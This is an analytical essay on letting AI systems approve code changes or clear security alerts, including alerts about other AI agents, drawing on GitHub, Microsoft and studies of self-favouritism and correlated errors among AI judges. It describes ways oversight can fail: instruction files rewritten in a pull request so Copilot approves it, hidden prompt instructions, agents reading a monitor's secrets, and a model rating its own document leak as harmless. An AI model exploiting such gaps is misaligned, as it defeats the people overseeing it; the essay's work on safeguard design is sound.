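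GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, has a cloud agent that writes code changes and opens pull requests, and a code review feature that reads them, usually in less than 30 seconds.

If an engineer asks Copilot for a change, the engineer's approval does not count toward the required number of approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. In effect, GitHub treats the engineer as a co-author of the change. This is stricter than manual approval in Claude Code or Codex, where the person who set the task also answers the agent's requests.

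Copilot's reviews are advisory by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, in public preview since 1 September, that lets Copilot give an approval that counts as much as a colleague's. Administrators can turn it on for an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to the code that deletes customer records.

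| Response to a pull request | Does it count toward the required approvals? |
|---|---|
| Approval by a colleague who did not request the change | Yes |
| Approval by the person who asked Copilot for the change | No |
| Copilot's ordinary review, with comments | No |
| Copilot's assessment that the change is ready to approve | No |
| Copilot's formal approval, where administrators allow it | Yes |

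If someone adds changes to a pull request after Copilot approves it, GitHub dismisses the approval and Copilot has to review the pull request again.

In August, GitHub (2026) had also extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. Neither the September announcement nor GitHub's guide to code review says whether Copilot's approval of its own agent's work counts. If it does, an engineer could ask Copilot to rewrite the shop's deletion code, Copilot could approve the result, and a repository that requires one approval would accept it. Only Copilot's approval would count, even if the engineer had read every line. A company can guard against this by requiring two approvals, since at least one should then have to come from a second person.

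Copilot also takes instructions from project files, such as REVIEW.md or AGENTS.md, that tell it what to check. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot reads the version in the proposed change, so that programmers can test new instructions before merging them. Once Copilot's approval counts, the author of a change can use the same pull request to rewrite the instructions Copilot follows in deciding whether to approve it. So can an agent that has permission to edit those files. Administrators could leave the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve, which ought to mean that a person must approve any change to them.

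Whoever requests the review can also choose its depth. "Lite" looks for glaring problems, while "Balanced" uses a model that reasons more. GitHub's guide doesn't mention a minimum level for an approval to count.

GitHub has a separate human check on running code that Copilot has written. Many projects have workflows, which are automated jobs that test or publish the software, and some of these can access passwords and other secrets. When Copilot's agent proposes a change, the workflows wait until a person presses a button to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open source project. Since March, administrators have been able to remove this check so that tests run sooner, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository. Administrators can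 keep the human approval or remove it, but GitHub does not offer an AI approver for this step.

### Approval steps in Microsoft Copilot Studio

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, goes further in Copilot Studio, a separate product for building agents and automated business processes. Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes approval processes that combine manual stages, AI stages and conditions. In an AI stage, a model reads the company's instructions and any attached documents, then approves or rejects the request and gives a reason.

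In Microsoft's main example, an AI stage screens an expense claim first. If it approves a claim of $5,000 or less, the process ends there. A larger claim goes to a manager, then to another AI stage that checks the budget, and finally to the finance department. Microsoft writes that human review "always" keeps people in control, but in this example their only part in the smaller claims is setting the rules and the threshold in advance.

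Sometimes the model cannot decide. Microsoft illustrates this with a $400 expense and contradictory instructions to approve anything under $500 and reject anything over $300. By default, an undecided request continues to the next stage, which is a sensible escalation if that stage is a person. In the expense example, however, the next stage is the condition that checks the amount, and $400 is below the limit. Read literally, the process would approve a claim that neither the model nor a person had approved, so a company that copied the example would need to send undecided claims to a person. If the credits that pay for the model run out, the request stalls instead.

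Copilot Studio also separates human approvers, perhaps unintentionally. Microsoft warns that assigning the same person to more than one stage makes the process fail. It gives no such warning about AI stages, so one model could both screen an expense and check the budget for it.

The software records the model's input, decision and reason. Approvers can see the AI decisions in the history of a completed request. To check small expenses that no person approved, a finance team has to regularly open a separate activity screen, which shows every run of the company's AI stages.

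Microsoft recommends following the AI stage with a human one for sensitive matters, including financial transactions, legal decisions and personnel actions. Yet in announcing AI approvals, Microsoft suggested using them for invoices, purchase orders, contracts and leave requests, and claimed that AI "follows your rules exactly". The documentation is more realistic. In it, Microsoft advises customers to avoid subjective terms, test borderline cases and choose stronger models where possible, which would matter little if the model always followed the rules.

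In March 2026, the documentation still labelled these features as a preview, not meant for production use. An earlier Microsoft notice, reposted by the IT company itelio, had scheduled multistage approvals for general release on 15 October 2025.

### The argument for ending human code review

GitHub and Microsoft let customers choose between human and AI approval. Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI should already be approving most code. His paper is a position statement based on earlier studies.

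Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge of the code and keep the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this faster and at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and feedback often takes more than a day. As agents write more code, human reviewers either become a bottleneck or approve changes without reading them properly. He proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that a person step in when that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold.

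Despite the title, he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. That would probably include the shop's deletion code but not its help pages. GitHub's option to limit Copilot's approvals to certain files could implement this policy, at least where the risk depends on which file someone changes.

Monperrus is right that a fixed number of reviewers cannot keep up with unlimited growth in code. His claim that people approve agent-written code without proper review has weaker support, because he cites a Microsoft paper from 2015, years before today's coding agents. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is more relevant, but its testers were answering short permission prompts. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code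 than on human-written code. Reviewers who approve without reading would have little to discuss, but the extra rounds could also mean that the AI-generated code was worse or harder to understand.

Much of Monperrus's evidence on agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The best agents solved more than 70% of the tasks by late 2025. But reviewing takes a different skill, noticing problems that nobody has reported. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* studies reviewing itself, and its results are less favourable to AI. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than the human ones were.

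Programmers can ignore good advice and accept bad advice, so the adoption rate does not measure whether the suggestions were correct. The rate also covers comments, whereas a company deciding whether to count Copilot's approvals needs to know how many harmful changes Copilot would approve. Whether a reviewer's suggestions are useful or useless does not establish whether it would block dangerous changes.

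Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change where a person would express doubt. He recommends requiring several independent agents to agree and training them to abstain when unsure. Agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or a variable name, and that no complete defence exists. On GitHub, the instruction files in the proposed branch would be an obvious place to hide such instructions.

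People also learn from reviewing. If the shop's payment code fails at night, it helps that a second engineer has read it. Monperrus suggests that agents could explain each change on demand, but engineers would learn only from the explanations they requested. He recognises that teams would lose some informal exchange and proposes replacing it with mentoring and pair programming, in which two people write code together. Both would use some of the time that AI review saves.

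### Alerts in security operations centres

A code reviewer decides whether a change may go ahead, while analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions, decide what to do about something that may already have happened. Software alerts them to events such as an unusual login or a suspicious file. The research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the next step, alert screening, as filtering, ranking, grouping and adding context to alerts to determine which deserve an analyst's attention.

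An AI agent can triage alerts with different degrees of authority. If it only adds context, a person still clears each alert. If it ranks the alerts, a person has the final say in theory, but may never reach the bottom of the list. If it closes alerts as false alarms, it makes the decision itself, and a person will review a closed alert only if something prompts them to.

Most published figures on alert volumes come from companies that sell security products. In a survey for the network security company Illumio, 67% of teams reported an average of more than 2,000 alerts a day, or about one every 42 seconds, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). Kohgadai (2025), in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, gives an average of 960 a day across all organisations and 3,181 at companies with at least 20,000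 employees. His employer, Prophet Security, which sells AI systems for investigating alerts, surveyed nearly 300 security professionals for the report.

The surveys asked different people and probably counted different things, and their sponsors benefit if the problem looks severe. At ten minutes per alert, even the lower figure of 960 alerts would take 160 hours, or 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 2,000 alerts would take about 42 analysts.

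As a result, many alerts go unanswered. Kohgadai reports that teams do not investigate 40% of them. Vectra AI, another supplier, surveyed 1,450 security professionals and found that 63% of alerts were left unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*.

Figures for the share of alerts that are false are less certain. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that false-positive rates were high. Their answers can describe the work, but the sample is too small to establish a rate for the industry, so the 99% in the title is not a safe planning figure. Illumio's survey found that teams spend an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives. Anton Chuvakin, a security monitoring specialist, wrote on Security Boulevard (2024) that he did not know whether false-positive rates had risen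 over the years. He could not recall any year in which alert fatigue had been close to solved, although suppliers had been promising a solution since the late 1990s.

Unread alerts make the argument for AI clearance stronger in security operations than in code review. An unreviewed pull request leaves the main code unchanged, but an intruder can keep working while a security alert goes unread. If a team skips 40% of its alerts at random and judges the rest perfectly, it will still miss 40% of the alerts about real intrusions. A triage agent that read every alert and wrongly closed 10% of those about real intrusions would do better, even though a 10% miss rate sounds alarming on its own.

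However, analysts skip some kinds of alert more than others. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, overloaded analysts write blanket rules that suppress classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign. The alerts they skip may therefore contain fewer real intrusions than average, which would put the team's miss rate below 40%. But skilled attackers can exploit these habits by triggering only the kinds of alert that analysts ignore.

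An unread alert has one advantage over a wrongly closed one, because someone investigating a later problem can see that nobody has looked at it. The verdict on a closed alert may persuade the investigator to move on.

### Limiting, recording and reopening closures

Before a triage agent closes any alerts, the company has to decide which ones the agent may close. It could sort them by consequence, an approach suggested by GitHub's file limits. The agent could close alerts about outside login attempts that all failed, since a mistake there would probably do little harm. Alerts about administrator accounts, or about data that has left the company, would stay open until a person cleared them, however confident the agent was.

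The company also needs a record that lets someone else check the decision. Copilot Studio's log of inputs, decisions and reasons is a good start. For a security alert, the record should also include the evidence the agent looked up, the version of the model, its instructions, and whether any person saw the case. If a later version of the model proves unreliable, the company can find every alert that version closed. A model's written reason may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the evidence is more useful than the reason. NIST's example of access and audit staff implies that the team running the triage agent should not control this record.

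Closed alerts should also be easy to reopen. GitHub dismisses an approval when the code changes, and a security team could similarly reopen an alert when new evidence arrives. Suppose the shop's triage agent closes an alert on Monday about an engineer's login from Portugal, because the engineer is on holiday there. On Wednesday, the same account reads the whole address table at three in the morning. The software should reopen Monday's alert and show it alongside the new activity. OpenAI's responders had no such link between the June and July alerts.

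Reopening an alert does little good if the underlying data are gone. If the shop deletes its network logs after 30 days and discovers an intruder after 60, nobody can reconstruct the login from Portugal. The shop therefore needs to keep the evidence for at least as long as an intruder might plausibly go unnoticed.

### How much a sample of closures can prove

To find out how often the triage agent is wrong, analysts can re-examine a random sample of the alerts it closed. They should do this before they see its verdict, or they may simply agree with it. If a share p of all closures is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is:

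(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose the agent closes 1,800 alerts a day and analysts recheck 30 of them. If they find no mistakes in 30 days, they have checked 900 alerts and can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ 900, or about 0.33%. But the agent has closed 54,000 alerts in that time, so an error rate below that limit could still mean up to 180 wrongly closed alerts, some of which might concern the same intrusion.

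| Checks without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong closures this allows among 54,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 540 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 180 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 54 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |

The checks in the last row would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. The calculation assumes that the analysts recognise every mistake they see. If a well-disguised intrusion fools an analyst as it fooled the agent, the analyst will record the closure as correct.

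A company can measure the miss rate with less work by planting alerts from simulated attacks. Every planted alert represents an attack, so analysts do not have to search through thousands of false alarms to find one. If the agent wrongly closes 10 of 100 planted alerts, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably between 6% and 17%. The result applies only to attacks that somebody thought to simulate. Random rechecks can find others, so the two methods work better together.

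The published figures on alert volumes and false positives describe analysts' workload, so they cannot be used to decide whether an AI system's sign-off counts. A supplier's claim that its agent closes 90% of alerts would not help either, because an agent could reach 100% by closing every alert.

### When the alert concerns the company's own agent

Security teams mostly use triage to find outsiders, such as a thief with a stolen password. The triage model has no connection with the thief, and the company that runs it wants to catch the thief. Either of these may be untrue when the alert concerns an AI agent, because the agent may be a copy of the triage model, with the same blind spots, and the company may have reasons to keep the agent running.

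A closer comparison is an alert about an employee, because the shop's database agent also has a valid account and a legitimate reason to open customer tables. The triage agent has to work out whether the copying went beyond what the engineer asked for, and a list of known attack methods will not settle that. Claude Code's classifier often failed at the same kind of judgment. A security team would not let an employee under suspicion close the case, and would hesitate to give it to someone who depended on that employee's work.

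For some software, NIST defines independence more strictly than AC-5 requires for people. Filters that inspect data passing between security zones count as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two copies of one model would fail that test. NIST did not write the definition for AI reviewers, and passing the test would not guarantee that two models make different errors, because models with different code may still have learned from much of the same text.

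A company may also find it hard to tell whether two agents are separate. NIST notes that violations of separation of duties can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider all the systems together. The shop might buy its database agent from one supplier and its triage agent from another without knowing that both use the same model. OpenAI, for example, no longer names the model behind Codex's reviewer.

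The two agents also need separate accounts and passwords. In July, OpenAI's agents read some of the secrets of a tool that monitored them. An agent that obtains the triage system's credentials might be able to close alerts about itself, even if the two models are independent. An outside intruder could do the same, but an agent already inside the company needs fewer steps.

The main reason for letting AI close security alerts is their volume, which may be less of a problem for alerts about agents. The monitor that OpenAI described in March left its staff only about seven alerts a day to read. A company with so few alerts could let only people clear them and use its sampling to check sessions the monitor did not flag. A company with many more agents, or with a monitor that raises more false alarms, might soon face the same backlog as a security operations centre.

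## Whether one AI system may clear alerts about another: arguments and experiments

Suppose the online shop's monitor raises an alert because the database agent has copied customer addresses to an outside server. The agent could clear the alert itself by explaining the copying in the same session. A copy of its model could read the record in a new session and decide whether to clear the alert. Or the shop could give the record to a different model, perhaps from another developer.

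Separation of duties forbids an agent from clearing its own alerts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives a practical reason for this: a check should compare what happened with what the user asked for, and asking the model whether it succeeded does not do that. It is less clear whether a copy of the agent, or a different model, is separate enough to clear the alerts.

### Reasons to let an AI system clear alerts

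Security teams leave many alerts unread, while a reviewer agent can read all of them. Instead of clearing alerts, the agent could sort them by urgency, but people may still never read the ones at the bottom of a long list.

An AI system can also decide within seconds, which matters if the alert has paused an agent in the middle of useful work. For the same problem in software security, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions software may take at machine speed, and limit them to actions the organisation can reverse in time. Cutting an agent's outside connection usually meets that condition, but clearing a real alert often doesn't, because the agent may then send data that nobody can get back. The need for speed is therefore a better argument for stopping agents automatically than for clearing alerts automatically.

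The third advantage is steady attention. A model does not tire between the first alert and the five-thousandth, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But a model that misjudges one kind of alert is likely to misjudge the next alert of that kind, so an attacker who finds an explanation that gets an alert cleared can use it again. Consistent mistakes are easier to correct, however, because once someone notices one, the company can search for similar alerts and reopen them.

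### Reasons to leave clearance to people

A named manager can be held accountable for an AI system that wrongly clears an alert, though the system itself cannot. Ghanem accepts most of this argument. He reserves three functions for people, none of which requires approving each action: deciding what the system is supposed to do, being accountable for it, and being able to halt it from outside.

By that reasoning, an AI system could clear routine alerts under a policy that a person is responsible for, but it should not clear an alert that requires deciding what the policy means. If the shop never decided whether its backup supplier may hold customer addresses, a model that clears an alert about this makes that decision for the shop.

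Manipulation is a separate worry, because text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Ghanem cites research in which inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model also fooled others with a similar structure. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping such text away from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's classifier, or by using ordinary software to check whether the server belongs to an approved supplier. Persuasive text can't change the result of a check against a list, but the check covers only what someone thought to include.

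People lose information when they stop seeing ordinary alerts. Suppose a reviewer agent clears seven alerts in a week, each raised because the database agent read slightly more of the address table than before. Every alert has an innocent explanation, but an engineer who saw all seven might ask why the amount keeps growing. Software can search a year of cleared alerts for such patterns faster than any engineer, if the company keeps the records and someone sets up the search. But the search does not give staff the practice they need to judge an unusual alert when one reaches them.

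The remaining objection is that the reviewer will miss whatever the agent missed. Researchers have tested this, though mostly on tasks other than alert clearance.

### When a model judges what it has just done

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models as monitors of their own actions. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a small change to a program, and then rated whether it was correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared as text supplied by a user. The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked.

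The ratings were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round was therefore about 1% in a new conversation and about 11% in a single response.

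Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed planted instructions when the conversation presented the patch as its own work.

Explicitly telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, with average ratings usually staying within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently help either. The bias came mainly from the patch's place in the conversation, so a company can avoid most of it by starting a new session for the review. The leniency in these tests did not depend on models deliberately protecting copies of themselves, which researchers have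 suggested they might do.

Claude Sonnet 4 separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly when another model had written them, even when the format presented them as its own. Its score fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 on patches it had written itself. A company that tests a self-monitoring agent only on stored examples from other sources would therefore overestimate how well the agent monitors itself. The tasks were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the effect is in long sessions of real work.

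### A copy in a new session

A model in a new session no longer has the earlier conversation but keeps the same training, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gives evidence that some favouritism survives. In the study, models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it, even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken the bias either.

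Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) doubt that much of what earlier studies measured was favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by accident. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, its choice comes from difficulty judging the answers rather than favouritism.

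They applied this check to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own, although its average probability of 33.5% of voting for its own had made it appear to favour them. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own wrong answers by 22.9 percentage points on a test of general instructions, so some models do have this bias.

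This is a good correction, but it gives a company little more reason to let a copy clear alerts. Clearing a real alert does as much damage when the copy is confused by the case as when it favours its own kind. The copy is also likely to be confused by the same cases in which the agent went wrong.

Ghanem expresses this as a formula, adapted from older research on software faults:

chance that a mistake escapes = average mistake rate × average miss rate + covariance

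The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer struggle with the same tasks. Suppose half of the shop's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the agent oversteps 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of those mistakes. On hard tasks the figures are 9% and 45%. The averages are 5% and 25%, which would suggest that 1.25% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. The true figure is higher:

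(1% × 5% + 9% × 45%) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.05%

The size of the covariance for two copies of one model is unsettled. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the agent's own model family is close to a second sample from the same source, so the two together miss nearly as much as one alone. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that using separate sessions may not remove all of the correlation, and leaves open whether separate sessions are enough or the reviewer must be a different model.

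A company can measure whether its own AI reviewer and agent share weaknesses. Ghanem's test divides the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone planted independently. A result of 1 means the reviewer and agent fail independently, and a higher result means they share weaknesses.

### A model from another developer

Using a model from a different developer to review alerts helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

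Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even after the researchers controlled for developer and design. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on one set and seven on the other.

The same study had some models grade the work of others. When a judge shared a model's error, it graded the error as correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own developer. A reviewer that made the same mistake as an agent about what the shop permits would likewise clear the alert.

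Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. Counting agreements would mislead, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time already agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

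It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects quality, since accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

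More recent tests of whether AI judges favour models from their own family have had mixed results. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of openly available models make 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No model judged its own text. Answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from the other judges, and allowing for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety that used leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of leniency towards models from the judge's own family. Perhaps a judge's preferences matter less when a safety violation is clear than when both answers are acceptable, but neither study tested that explanation.

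Shared mistakes matter more for clearance than favouritism does, and here the 2026 results mostly confirm the earlier ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used the majority view as the correct answer. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

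effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. The errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two models from OpenAI or two from Meta.

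People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 votes, on a test with fixed answers. He estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between four and six votes, assuming the people are interchangeable. He cautions that the correlation may differ on tasks such as code review.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online retail, offers more support for using a model from a different developer. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the whole panel did better than any single judge. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared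 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Programming is closer to what the shop's agent does. Ghanem describes an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, particularly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The experiment had not yet been peer reviewed.

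People also make the same mistakes as one another. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. He answers that a reviewer only needs to be independent of the agent under review, and that people learn differently from language models. But he adds that a person who reads the model's verdict before forming a view loses much of that independence. He would measure independence for each pair of agent and reviewer, and measure it again whenever a model changes.

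### An example with 5,090 alerts

Suppose that over some period the shop's monitor raises 90 true alerts and 5,000 false ones. A reviewer agent clears 95% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. Now suppose instead that the reviewer shares the monitored agent's reasoning, accepts more of its excuses and clears 30% of the true alerts. All of these rates are assumptions. At ten minutes per alert, the three arrangements compare as follows:

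| Arrangement | False alerts left for people | True alerts left for people | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything | 5,000 | 90 | about 850 hours |
| Reviewer clears 5% of true alerts | 250 | about 85 | about 56 hours |
| Reviewer clears 30% of true alerts | 250 | 63 | about 52 hours |

A reviewer that misses 5% of planted cases but 30% of the agent's own cases scores 6 on Ghanem's test. Yet staff would find it hard to distinguish the two reviewers from the alerts left for them to read. One reviewer leaves about 335 alerts and the other 313, and at least a fifth are real in both cases, so the queue looks healthy even when 27 real alerts have been wrongly cleared.

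Having a person read every alert is safer only if that person reads them well. Suppose someone reading the shorter queue recognises 90% of the true alerts in it. That person finds about 77 of the original 90 with the better reviewer and about 57 with the worse one. Someone who reads all 5,090 alerts would have to recognise more than 85% of the true ones to beat the first result, and more than 63% to beat the second.

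Anthropic's testers did poorly with repeated prompts, so a single reader seems unlikely to sustain 85% over 850 hours of mostly false alerts, and even 63% may be optimistic. The example therefore favors a reviewer with a low miss rate, and possibly one with a mediocre miss rate, over a single exhausted reader. But the shop cannot know which kind of reviewer it has unless it plants alerts or checks some of the cleared ones.

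### Rules between full clearance and none

As a compromise, the shop could let the AI reviewer add context to an alert and raise its severity, but never lower it. The reviewer could look up who owns the outside server and mark the alert as urgent, but only a person could clear it. This would prevent the AI reviewer from closing a real alert. All 5,090 alerts would stay in the queue, but if the added context cut the reading time to four minutes each, the total would fall from about 850 hours to 340.

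The rule still lets the reviewer lower an alert in effect by raising thousands of others, because people read the urgent alerts first. The shop could limit how many alerts the reviewer may raise and have people read some from the bottom of the queue. Staff should also see the raw evidence before the reviewer's explanation, so that they form their own view.

Another possibility is to let the AI system acknowledge alerts but not clear them. A person who ignores such an alert will still find it open later. But the AI system's acknowledgment must not stop the pager, so the shop should record it as a receipt and keep the deadline for a human response running. The rule is more useful if the reviewing AI system may also pause the agent, because its fast response can then prevent harm. The rule does not reduce how much people have to read.

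Letting the AI system clear only low-severity alerts saves more work. Suppose 4,000 of the false alerts and 10 of the true ones are low-severity. Even the worse reviewer would then wrongly clear about three true alerts instead of 27, and people would read about 1,290 alerts. If they also checked a random 300 of the cleared alerts, they would have only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the three.

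This rule doesn't limit a reviewer that is allowed to downgrade an alert and then clear it, so the shop should combine the rule with the ban on lowering severity. Several minor alerts can also add up to a serious one, as with the agent that read a little more of the address table each time.

Finally, the shop could require a model from another developer to agree before an alert is cleared. If both models wrongly clear 5% of true alerts, the share that both clear is:

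5% × 5% + r × 5% × 95%

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With no correlation, the two would together clear about 0.2 of the 90 true alerts. At the correlation that *SynthAVE* measured between families, 0.34, they would clear about 1.7, and at its figure for one family, 0.53, about 2.5. A single reviewer clears 4.5. The second opinion is worth having, but it gives much less protection than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. These correlations come from retail labels, so the figures for alerts could be quite different.

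*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI systems certify a decision, conservatively assumes that the errors of models from one family are highly correlated, perhaps completely, unless there is better evidence. If they are completely correlated, a second copy's agreement adds nothing. The paper claims that mixing families limits the risk of shared failures, but not that it eliminates them.

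The requirement means that the shop must pay for two reviews and send its records to another company. People also receive more false alerts, because either model can keep one open. The table compares the rules, using the same assumed rates as before. For the last row, the second model has a miss rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.34 with the first.

| Rule | Alerts people read | True alerts wrongly cleared (5% reviewer) | True alerts wrongly cleared (30% reviewer) |
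|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds context and may raise severity | 5,090 | 0 | 0 |
| AI acknowledges only | 5,090 | 0 | 0 |
| AI clears low-severity alerts, people check 300 | about 1,590 | fewer than 1 | 3 |
| Another developer's model must agree | about 490 | about 2 | about 4 |
| One AI reviewer clears alone | 313 to 335 | 4 or 5 | 27 |

The table counts only the AI systems' mistakes, so its zeros would be misleading for an organization whose staff cannot read 5,090 alerts carefully. For such an organization, requiring a second model looks like the best tradeoff, provided that people still clear the alerts with the most serious possible consequences.

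### An agent with more authority

Some designs give the decision to a higher-ranking AI system. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a "more-authorized agent" may answer an escalation. It can approve or reject the proposed action, change or delay it, reduce the first agent's permissions, or undo earlier steps. Permissions can only shrink as one agent delegates to another, so an agent cannot gain permissions by delegating a task.

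This addresses the objection that an agent might enlarge its own authority, but not the problem of shared errors, because the definition of an escalation allows the higher agent to run on the same model. A copy with an administrator's permissions has the same blind spots as a copy without them, and its mistakes can do more damage. Tests of the prototype confirmed that permissions shrink correctly and that others can reconstruct the records, but did not examine whether a more-authorised agent makes better decisions.

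Kim and colleagues found that their tiered medical system, in which a higher agent can send an escalation back, did better than the alternatives on four of five safety tests, so review by higher tiers can work. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and using more advanced models in that tier improved the results. The system that reads a case first is especially important because later tiers may never receive what it fails to pass on.

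If a higher agent at the shop rejects an escalation about the copied addresses, it has in practice cleared the alert. The shop could let that agent cut connections, withdraw permissions or restore a table without waiting for anyone, because a person can reverse those steps in the morning. But a person should decide whether the database agent may reconnect to the outside server, however much authority the higher agent has.
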